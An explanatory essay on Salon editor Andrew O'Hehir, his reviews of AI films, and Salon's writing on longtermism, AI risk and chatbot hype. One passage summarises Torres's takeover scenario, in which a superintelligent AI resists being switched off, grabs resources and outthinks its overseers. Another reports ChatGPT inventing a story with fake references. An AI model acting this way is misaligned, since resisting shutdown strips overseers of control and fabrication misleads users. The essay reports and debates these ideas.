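# Andrew O'Hehir of Salon on AI, longtermism and the technology billionaires

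## O'Hehir's career, and the ideas he writes about

Andrew O'Hehir has worked since 1997 at Salon, an online magazine of politics and culture. He was a film critic there for many years, and more recently has been a columnist on international relations and one of the magazine's most senior editors. Salon has also published critical articles on artificial intelligence (AI) and on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

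### Career

O'Hehir worked in print before joining Salon. According to his Salon biography, *Andrew O'Hehir*, he was the founding editor of SF Weekly, a San Francisco newspaper, in the early 1990s. Another version of the page lists him as the paper's editor in the mid-1990s and doesn't mention the founding. Both can be true if he started the paper and stayed. He was also an editor at the music magazine SPIN, though Salon gives no dates.

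O'Hehir joined Salon when it was two years old. Several former San Francisco Examiner journalists founded it in 1995 with startup money from technology companies, including Apple and Adobe, according to Nieman Lab's profile of the magazine. It was one of the first prominent magazines to exist only on the web, and it mixed political commentary with essays and arts criticism, generally from a liberal point of view. O'Hehir began on the arts side and has covered most of that range. He has also written for the New York Times, the Washington Post, the science magazine Nautilus and the film magazine Sight and Sound, and three of his plays have been staged.

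Salon's pages differ on his present rank. Both of those versions of his biography call him executive editor, while a third and a fourth call him acting editor in chief. He has evidently held both posts, but none of the four versions is dated, so it is unclear which post came first or when he took up either. Salon's *Erin Keane*, the biography of a colleague, lists her as a former editor in chief who is now chief content officer. He may have been filling the post she left, though Salon gives no date for her move.

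His bylines don't help either, because Salon probably adds his later title to everything he has written. The site prints "Executive Editor" beside his name on a film review from 1999, when he had been there about two years, and on an interview from 2015.

The 2015 interview gives a sense of O'Hehir's politics. In *P.J. O'Rourke on why Trump will collapse, Ann Coulter's a fraud*, O'Hehir (2015) spoke to O'Rourke, a conservative humorist, on the occasion of a documentary about National Lampoon, the satirical magazine O'Rourke had once edited. O'Hehir soon turned the conversation to Donald Trump, then a candidate for the Republican nomination. He described Salon as "strongly identified with the liberal, Democratic end of the spectrum" and placed himself on the left, but told O'Rourke he had repeatedly insisted in its pages that the Republican Party had honorable traditions the left should take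 seriously. Though he leaned toward the view that beheading the French king "was a good start", he thought Edmund Burke's caution about the Revolution was well founded.

He also talked about politicians much as a critic talks about actors. He said Trump was "playing a larger-than-life character" perfected over years on television. The conservative commentator Ann Coulter struck him as "basically a performance artist or a prankster" whose extreme positions were a calculated rebranding. O'Rourke expected Trump's campaign to fail because of its own absurdity, and O'Hehir encouraged him to elaborate on that prediction without endorsing it.

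### Films about intelligent machines

O'Hehir was writing about thinking machines by April 1999, when he reviewed *The Matrix*. In the film, a hacker called Neo discovers that the everyday world is an illusion, that machines have enslaved humanity, and that he may be its prophesied savior. In *Short attention spawn*, O'Hehir (1999) called the film "a primer on Zen Buddhism and a parable of the Second Coming", as well as a video game. He enjoyed it a good deal but would not defend it on intellectual grounds. He thought the directors were serious about their craft "if about nothing else", and he called the talk of oracles and saviors "pseudo-spiritual hokum" that would delight fourteen-year-old boys and anyone who still had one inside them.

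The religious language comes from the film, which has a messiah and a prophecy, so a reviewer could hardly avoid it. O'Hehir was teasing filmmakers and made no claim about real computers. He did touch on the culture of computing in one aside, where he found it amazing that movies could still make people sitting in front of a computer look as if they were doing something "cool and dangerous".

Two later Salon pieces on AI films are very probably his as well. Both carry the label "Executive Editor", which Salon puts beside his name on other old articles. Keane has also held that title, but she joined Salon in 2014, after the first piece appeared in December 2013. The attribution is still an inference, so the views in both pieces are best treated as probably his.

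The 2013 piece concerns Spike Jonze's *Her*, in which Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's love letters for a living, falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. Samantha has a voice but no body. She names herself, sorts his email, and becomes jealous of his former wife. In Salon's review of *Her* (2013), the critic found the story moving and plausible, and described Samantha as roughly what Apple's voice assistant Siri would be if taken to its logical extreme. To the critic, the philosophical question of whether a self-aware program can be a person seemed "entirely irrelevant" given that Theodore and the people around him already treated her as one. The critic compared the mild disapproval the couple face to how people treated gay or interracial couples twenty years earlier.

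O'Hehir most admired the scale of the change in Jonze's film. People walk through the malls of Los Angeles talking to invisible companions, and the new software is producing "a major social change almost no one is noticing". He did not think the film was about "a social or technological apocalypse", or at least not exactly one in which robots take over the world. His review is mostly warm, though somewhat uneasy, and describes the film's future as "like a dystopia that doesn't recognize itself as such". He also wondered where a newly created program had picked up such feminine habits, which raises the question of what its makers had built into it, but he did not pursue this.

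Four months later, O'Hehir's tone was very different. *Transcendence*, directed by the cinematographer Wally Pfister, stars Johnny Depp as Will Caster, a scientist who hopes to build a thinking machine. Anti-technology radicals shoot him with a radioactive bullet, his mind goes into a supercomputer before he dies, and the resulting machine connects itself to the internet and starts to remake the world. In Salon's *"Transcendence" and Hollywood's bizarre techno-idiocy* (2014), O'Hehir compared both films' machines to gods. Samantha was like "the distant deity of liberal Protestant theology", while the uploaded Caster was the overbearing God of the Old Testament, power-hungry and petulant.

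Here O'Hehir's ridicule extends beyond the film. Caster talks about the "singularity", the supposed point at which artificial intelligence overtakes our own, and O'Hehir thought his lines might have come from a 1999 issue of Wired magazine. Technology's boosters came across as naive, and its enemies in the film as "small-minded Luddite reactionaries" who carry out assassinations. Pfister had told an interviewer that he wanted audiences to connect with both sides, and had asked why, if technology can better society, people should not use it to wipe out pollution and heal the sick. O'Hehir replied that wanting machines to cure cancer with no downside is barely a thought, since nobody takes the other side.

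The critic then turned to the film's politics. In the film's logic, Caster's machine would have cleaned the air and restored sight to the blind if the radicals had left him alone. The film also treats switching off a smartphone as a very short step from murder. Its lesson is that viewers are better off staying consumers and not asking who controls the machinery, which the critic called "militant conformism". This is a fairly hostile reading of a plot, but it locates the danger in the people who own and direct a technology.

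In 2014, O'Hehir worried about governments, and technology companies and their owners hardly figure in his argument. He thought real "government spies and spooks" were a greater danger than any supervillain in a spy film. Hollywood may prefer stories about being watched by a jealous husband with superpowers because that is more flattering than being watched by an "impersonal bot-God", a faceless bureaucracy with computers.

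In the rest of the essay, O'Hehir asks why films handle computing so badly. He takes his answer from Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, two German philosophers who wrote in 1944 about mass entertainment as an industry. They foresaw that television might make the film studios look as old-fashioned as a symphony orchestra. O'Hehir thought the internet had gone much further, by persuading its users that consuming something is also a way of creating it. A film cannot imitate that feeling of taking part. It reminds its audience that someone manufactured the story and may have an agenda, "as the Internet appears not to do". He suspected that the web had an agenda too, but that it was better disguised.

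Both pieces are about the stories people tell about intelligent machines, and about whom those stories serve. Neither contains a forecast about AI or any argument about whether a machine could really think or surpass human intelligence.

### The terms of the argument

The *Transcendence* essay uses the language of gods and prophecy as a joke, but there is a serious idea behind it. Some predictions about AI closely resemble apocalypticism, the old religious belief that history is nearing a final crisis, often followed by a transformed world. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," a line the Portland Mercury quoted in its review of *Transcendence*. Skepticblog's *The Immortalist* (2011), a review of a documentary about the inventor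 and futurist Ray Kurzweil, offers a rule of thumb, which is to distrust any prophet who expects the biggest event in human history to fall within the prophet's own lifetime. Every generation is tempted to think itself special, and most must be wrong. That is a fair reason to start out doubtful, but it can't settle the matter, because great changes do happen in somebody's lifetime, and a physicist who expected one from nuclear fission in 1939 had better reasons than wanting to feel special.

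Kurzweil also illustrates a related belief, salvationism, which holds that technology will deliver humanity from death, scarcity or other basic limits. Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil* describes a moment in the same documentary when he broods on the sadness of dying and then cheers up by "thinking about how I'm not going to die". The reviewer complained that the film never seriously questioned him. A hope this large makes AI hype tempting, which means claiming more than the evidence supports about what AI can do or soon will do. But the two are separate faults, because someone can exaggerate a product's abilities without believing that technology will save humanity.

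An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. A war that killed half the world's people would be horrific, but it would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. The AI example involves superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Researchers who worry about a real takeover mostly imagine a system that is indifferent to people, unlike the machines' agent in *The Matrix*, who despises them. The system pursues some goal of its own, people are in the way, and they can no longer switch it off. Taking an existential risk seriously does not in itself amount to apocalypticism, since a person may put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred, expect history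 to go on as usual, and still think the risk well worth reducing.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. If one charity prevents a death for every $5,000 it receives and another for every $50,000, an effective altruist gives to the first, even if the second has a more appealing cause. The obvious worry is that this method favors whatever is easy to count.

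Longtermists apply the same arithmetic to people who do not yet exist. If a trillion people will live in the future provided humanity survives, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million future lives on average (a trillion divided by a million). That could outweigh a program that saves a hundred thousand people today. The conclusion depends heavily on these numbers, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction, and the trillion is a guess. Philosophers also disagree about whether failing to bring someone into existence is a loss to anyone. Longtermists can answer that people routinely act on rough odds, and that future people will matter as much as we do when their time comes. Many effective altruists give only to causes that help people or animals alive now, so a criticism of longtermism does not necessarily apply to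 them. Two critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, group longtermism with other futurist ideologies under the label TESCREAL.

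## Salon's coverage of longtermism and AI, and O'Hehir's part in it

### Torres on Musk, superintelligence and marketing

Torres published much of their case against longtermism in Salon, where they were a contributing writer. Once a convert to the view, they came to call it quasi-religious. In *How Elon Musk sees the future* (July 2022), Torres argued that the decisions of Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX and then the richest person in the world, make most sense if he is a follower of the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom.

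The essay focuses on Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", which Musk had retweeted that May. Bostrom argues from total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize the total value in the universe, such as pleasure. We can do that by making people happier or by adding more happy people. So Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, a group of some 1,500 galaxies that includes our own. He got 10²³ biological humans per century, and at least 10³⁸ if conscious people can exist as computer simulations. Dividing the larger figure by the roughly three billion seconds in a century gives, rounded up, about 10²⁹ potential lives lost for every second we delay settling space. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so for a utilitarian of this kind, reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four".

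Torres objected that the theory treats people as containers for value, when they matter for their own sake, and that it makes every problem that does not threaten the far future seem minor, including racism and genocide. Bostrom had written that even the worst catastrophes of the past, such as the world wars, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres concluded that Musk's power should be reduced, starting with higher taxes, and that nobody should be rich enough to steer humanity's future alone.

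The weak point is the link to Musk. Torres pointed to his plans for Mars, his brain-implant company and his complaint that the rich have too few children, and matched each to something in Bostrom's writing. But people want to go to Mars for many reasons and, as Torres conceded, a retweet isn't always an endorsement. Better evidence came later that summer, when Musk called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". The argument about wealth doesn't depend on that link, since it would apply equally to a billionaire with no philosophy.

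Three weeks after the Musk essay, Torres (2022) argued in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* that the danger is real and that governments should act on it now. Many longtermists would have agreed. Salon's index of AI articles lists the piece under a blunter headline, "Will a super AI kill us all? Maybe".

Torres reasoned that a machine with a goal will try to stay on, because it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. It will also try to get more resources, because they help with almost any goal. If told to bring about world peace, it might kill everyone, since that would end all fighting. If forbidden to kill, it might lobotomize everyone instead. Each new rule leaves another gap, and Torres saw no way to be sure that every gap had been closed. Nor could anyone count on switching the machine off, because one that thinks a million times faster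 than we do would experience one of our minutes as about two years, which is plenty of time to plan.

Torres wanted a protest movement modeled on the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and was launching a "Campaign Against Advanced AI" that could push for either strict regulation or a halt to all research aimed at human-level AI. Torres leaned toward a halt, but admitted that hardly anyone had studied how to stop a technology from being developed.

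Torres used the longtermists' own arithmetic here, but on a sounder basis. Torres counted people and animals alive now, so the total was large without 10³⁸ simulated people.

Effective altruists were used to Torres by then, and some were tired of them. After another Salon essay on longtermism appeared that August, a commenter on the movement's forum replied to the post *Thoughts on Émile P. Torres' new article* with the complaint that "the worst thing about it is that it's a Salon article".

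In September Torres turned to how the movement presents itself. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of several effective altruist organizations, had just published a popular book, *What We Owe the Future*. Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, went through what MacAskill and others had written for fellow members. The best evidence comes from MacAskill, who weighed two definitions of longtermism in 2019. The weaker describes a view "particularly concerned" with long-run outcomes, while the stronger holds that we should be most concerned about those outcomes. He thought the stronger one was probably right, but came to prefer the weaker because more of the public, including policymakers, would find it attractive.

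Elsewhere in the essay, Torres guesses at motives. MacAskill and a colleague had estimated in 2021 that the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ digital people, yet his book says almost nothing about them. MacAskill said he had run out of space, but Torres suspected he thought the idea would put readers off. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and Torres thought Ord chose the figure because it was alarming enough to attract money without seeming hopeless. Torres may be right, but offers no evidence beyond the convenience of the number. The account of Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, is more troubling. She said that senior scholars tried to stop the publication of a paper she had co-written criticizing the field because they feared for their funding.

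### The reply in Asterisk

Torres and Gebru's label TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes for enhanced or superhuman minds, often spreading through space. Rationalism here means a community that tries to improve its reasoning and decisions. Torres has described the bundle as a secular religion and as profoundly dangerous.

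Ozy Brennan found some use in the label. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan compares two men the label covers. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. They disagree sharply, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future. An outsider who doesn't know this will struggle to follow the argument, much as a medieval peasant might need to learn about liberal democracy before Republicans and Democrats made sense.

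Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, and mistakes strange thought experiments for plans. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. Philosophers do discuss whether a tiny cut in extinction risk could justify killing people, but mostly as a paradox they want to resolve, and the people who have rearranged their lives around AI think disaster is fairly likely and fairly soon. Large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people. Torres had also complained about marketing, such as fundraising and advising members on how to talk to journalists. Brennan replies that all social movements do these things, and Torres's own campaign against advanced AI would presumably have had to do them too. That reply doesn't answer Cremer's complaint, which was about silencing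 critics.

Brennan thinks the quarrel over priorities is really about facts, because someone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, with or without longtermism. Torres's position in August 2022 lends this some support. Torres thought the risk from superintelligence might match or exceed that from climate change, and so wanted action on it for reasons unrelated to the trillions of people who might live in the future.

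Brennan also accuses Torres of rejecting technological progress, and asks what would happen to premature babies who need ventilators. The charge relies on essays published elsewhere, including one in which Torres called for us "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan allows that Torres may have put it more strongly than they meant. In Salon, Torres asked only for limits on one kind of AI research, but another of Brennan's objections applies to that essay too. Torres criticized Yudkowsky for backing a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries building AI, and Brennan doesn't see how Torres's own moratorium could be enforced without a similar threat.

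### The chatbot skeptics

Salon's next critical articles were about the AI systems themselves. Gary N. Smith, an economics professor at Pomona College, wrote for the magazine on January 1, 2023 about GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. Smith told the program that he had 47 pennies, threw away 44 and divided the rest into three groups, in an exchange reprinted by Mind Matters (2023). The correct answer is one penny per group. The program said three, and when asked if it was sure, explained that 44 divided by 3 is 14.4.

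Smith and a frequent co-author, Jeffrey Lee Funk, followed this with "AI chatbots can write, but can't think". Poynter (2023), a journalism institute, complained that even "write" was an exaggeration. In a February essay, Smith and Funk compared the excitement to the Dutch craze for tulip bulbs. Mind Matters' *Does New A.I. Live Up to the Hype?* (2023) reprinted the essay, and Futurism summarized it as a warning that a bubble would burst and expose the technology as mostly illusion.

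Their fullest statement was Salon's *Don't believe the hype* (March 19, 2023), which is very probably the article listed in Salon's index as "The ChatGPT grift". The stored article has no byline, but Mind Matters' *Dear Silicon Valley* (2023) attributes it to Smith and Funk. They wrote regularly for Mind Matters, whose parent organization calls human exceptionalism an "enduring truth", so at least one of their audiences wanted to hear this.

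Smith and Funk criticized Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had predicted that thinking programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and would make scientific discoveries some decades later. They replied that pundits had been forecasting the end of work for decades while productivity growth slowed. They also said that ChatGPT didn't understand what it wrote and that it made things up. It gave them a made-up account of Russia sending five bears into space, with the bears' names and invented references.

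They also discussed an experiment in which two MIT economics students gave 444 professionals short writing tasks. ChatGPT cut the time taken by 0.8 standard deviations and raised quality by 0.4, both sizable effects. Smith and Funk thought the tasks were boilerplate, and stressed that two weeks later two-thirds of the participants were not using ChatGPT at work. But about a third were using it, only months after its release. Smith and Funk concluded that language models were "more sizzle than steak", and at best good for rough drafts of low-value writing.

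They still held this view a year later. In an article that Mind Matters (2024) excerpted, they asked three chatbots about Boston neighborhoods where children with access to more library books scored higher on tests, and found no critical thinking in the answers.

At the end of 2026, the claim about rough drafts is plainly wrong. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem open since 1991. Altman had said discoveries of that sort were decades away. Smith and Funk's complaint about reliability has held up better. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave models questions that people find easy. The best five got at least 96% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently. There is still some support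 for the economic doubts too. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Whether investors have overpaid is a separate question, because people who buy shares at the peak can be ruined even if the technology works very well.

Torres also seems to have become more doubtful that AI will kill everyone. Torres (2023), a Salon essay from that August, has the headline *Will "godlike AI" kill us all*, followed by "Probably not". Editors often write headlines, so this is slight evidence that Torres's view changed. By November 2025, Salon's coverage had shifted toward who would benefit from AI. Salon (2025) set Musk's forecast of an economy run almost entirely by robots against questions about inequality and "who controls the future of work".

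### The interviews of June 2026

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology activist, answered that question in financial terms. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (June 22, 2026), he called AI the biggest technology bubble ever, at $1.4 trillion, double its size when he wrote his new book on the subject.

Doctorow attributes bubbles to companies' need to keep growing, not to greed. A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors pay far more for a company that is growing, and that company can buy other firms with its shares instead of cash. A company that has already sold to nearly everyone therefore badly needs a new story about growth, and AI firms' story is that their product will replace workers. Investors don't have to believe this story, only that a salesman can persuade bosses to fire people and buy the software, and that someone else will be holding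 the shares when it fails. In his book, he calls a worker who ends up under the machine's control a "reverse centaur", after automation theory's term "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine.

The interviewer wondered about an international moratorium on AI but worried that it could become an excuse for surveillance. Doctorow didn't want a moratorium. He asked for the Geneva Conventions at a bare minimum, and said that anyone who bombs a hospital should face a war crimes tribunal, whether or not a computer picked the target. He thought the most dangerous military use of AI so far was as an "accountability sink", something to blame. He thought nuclear weapons were the problem whether or not AI controlled them.

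He also told AI's critics that they were helping to sell it, because calling the technology uniquely evil supports its makers' claim to investors that it is extraordinary. He prefers to think of it as a plugin, like a new feature in a word processor. This may be shrewd tactical advice, but it has no bearing on whether AI is extraordinary, and settling a 35-year-old problem in mathematics is more than one would expect of a plugin. His one remark on longtermists, that they care only about 10⁵³ artificial people who might someday live on a dismantled Venus, is a caricature, and the interviewer did not challenge it. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, an admiring review from the AI safety side, objected to his "cynicism" about that movement. The reviewer disclosed using an AI model to help draft the rebuttal.

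A week earlier the same interviewer had spoken to John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whose Doomsday Clock stood at 85 seconds to midnight. Mecklin counts AI among the technologies that could threaten civilization and said the race between the United States and China to build it is dangerous. In Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026), the interviewer said that fear of AI benefits companies such as OpenAI, but that "the risks do exist, to some degree".

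### O'Hehir's part

Both interviews credit only a "News Editor". Troy Farah's Salon biography gives him that title, so he probably conducted them, but this isn't certain because the magazine tends to put current titles on old articles.

O'Hehir's role in these pieces, if any, is unknown. No one is known to have credited him with commissioning or editing any of them in an acknowledgment, interview or editor's note, and his Salon biography doesn't mention them. The article by Smith and Funk carries an advertisement for Salon's health and science newsletter, which is weak evidence that the science desk handled it.

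His senior post doesn't show that he chose these articles or agreed with them, because editors delegate and print things they disagree with. He could not have agreed with all of them. Torres leaned toward halting research on human-level AI, Doctorow opposed a moratorium, and Smith and Funk thought chatbots might be an expensive detour from human-level AI. Salon's AI index also includes articles from other outlets, among them one headlined "ChatGPT is great — you're using it wrong".

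## O'Hehir's own essays on AI, longtermism and Elon Musk

In Salon's *Elon’s dubious British romance* (November 2025), O'Hehir tried to explain why Musk had become so attached to the British far right. The essay carries only the label "Executive Editor", but Salon's *Topic* page on Musk credits it to O'Hehir. It is about Musk's character and politics, and mentions neither AI nor longtermism.

### Musk and Tommy Robinson

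The occasion was a burst of posts by Musk on X, his social network, in late October. Musk, who had already called civil war in Britain "inevitable", told the English to ally with "hard men, like Tommy Robinson" and fight, or they would all die. Robinson, whose real name is Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, was a founding member of the English Defence League, a far-right group that campaigned against what it called Islamic radicalism. Musk was apparently paying Robinson's legal fees in a criminal case.

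O'Hehir first considers money as Musk's motive. He quotes a Wired report in which experts suggested that Musk might be trying to destabilize the region politically so that governments would not use British and European internet laws against X. O'Hehir finds this plausible but not a full explanation. Musk's alarm strikes him as "heartfelt rather than calculated", and he thinks Musk is in love with an England that only ever existed in movies and children's books. He sees this romance as mixed up with Musk's business interests and his "incoherent techno-libertarian philosophy".

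The evidence for the romance is mostly biographical. Musk has largely English ancestry and grew up in the Anglican Church. He has lived in South Africa, Canada and the United States, but apparently never for long in Britain. O'Hehir concedes that this describes millions of people and is "scant evidence for a personality profile", but he offers one anyway, comparing Musk to the narrator of a Henry James story, an American who finds that England is not much like its novels.

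O'Hehir has a better argument about Germany, though he doesn't develop it. Musk also backed the AfD, a German far-right party, and then moved on. European internet law applies to X in Germany too, so if Musk only wanted to weaken regulation, he had good reason to stay interested. But Germany held its election in February 2025, and Musk may have moved on because the campaign was over.

Much of the essay is about Robinson, whom O'Hehir considers "a shameless professional grifter" exploiting other people's bigotry. Robinson has committed mortgage fraud, used a false passport to enter the United States, and gone to prison for spreading lies about a teenage Syrian refugee. In the early 2010s he left the far right, apologized and promised to help the police investigate extremism. According to O'Hehir, his repentance ended when his parole did, in 2015. He reportedly owes $2.6 million to creditors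 and $430,000 in taxes.

The case that Musk was apparently funding began when police stopped Robinson at the Channel Tunnel and he refused to give them his phone password. He was on his way to Spain in someone else's Bentley with about $20,000 in cash. O'Hehir treated the episode as an attempt to flee. A court acquitted Robinson two days after the essay appeared.

Robinson's record is a good reason not to trust him, but it doesn't show that Musk is "getting fleeced", as the essay's headline puts it. Legal fees are a trivial expense for someone so rich, and in return Musk gets a well-known ally who shares his views on immigration. O'Hehir briefly considers that Musk might admire Robinson as one showman admires another, but he prefers to think that Musk fell for the act and is "a lot dumber than he ought to be" given his success. Both could be true, and the essay offers little evidence to favor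 one over the other.

O'Hehir writes about public figures as performers, as he had in the 2015 interview with O'Rourke. Here he describes Musk as a gifted salesman and performer who has become someone else's "hopeless, hapless fanboy", and Robinson as doing a second-rate imitation of a Guy Ritchie gangster film. Musk had written that the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* lived in peace only because "the hard men of Gondor" protected them, which O'Hehir called an idiotic misreading. He doesn't say what is wrong with it, and Musk has a point, since armed Rangers guard the hobbits' borders in the novel without the hobbits' knowledge. But two hobbits also get the ring to the fire while the armies serve as a distraction.

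O'Hehir called Musk's warning to the English "apocalyptic", and it does have the usual elements of an apocalyptic story, with a final struggle close at hand and a man who can lead people through it. O'Hehir compared the warning with conditions in Britain rather than rejecting it for its religious overtones, which is the right way to answer a prediction of this kind. He agreed that Britain was in a real social and political crisis, which he attributed partly to immigration and even more to the economy after Brexit. But he pointed out that there were no troops in the streets, and that violence was nowhere near the level Americans have come to accept.

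### Musk's ideas and Musk's power

O'Hehir's account of Musk is hard to reconcile with the one Torres gave in Salon three years earlier, in which Musk's decisions make most sense as those of a longtermist. A man with an incoherent philosophy who acts on nostalgia, as O'Hehir describes Musk, is not basing his decisions on Bostrom's arithmetic. But O'Hehir doesn't mention Torres or Bostrom, and a reader could believe both that Musk is sentimental about England and that longtermism explains his rockets.

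O'Hehir says less about Musk's power than one might expect. Musk lifted Robinson's lifetime ban from the network in 2023, and later pinned "Free Tommy Robinson" to the top of his own feed while Robinson was in prison. O'Hehir treats both acts as signs of infatuation. They would matter just as much if Musk were shrewd and unsentimental, because the owner of a major network readmitted a banned activist and then promoted his cause. The 2014 review of *Transcendence*, which is probably O'Hehir's, complained that the film discouraged viewers from asking who controls the machinery. Musk controls some of it, but O'Hehir mostly asks what is wrong with him. O'Hehir proposes no remedy, whereas Torres wanted higher taxes on people like Musk.

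### AI risk

O'Hehir takes no position on AI risk in the essay. He doesn't deny the danger or call it a distraction from other harms. He also makes no claim about what AI can do or what AI companies are worth, and he doesn't compare belief in AI to a religion. He could have discussed the industry, because Musk had merged X into his AI company, xAI, that March, so the laws Musk supposedly wanted to escape applied to a network owned by an AI developer. But O'Hehir treats X only as a social network.

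O'Hehir may well have discussed AI elsewhere. His name doesn't appear in one older part of Salon's AI index, which runs to about April 2023, but that part covers only some of the magazine's writing on the subject.
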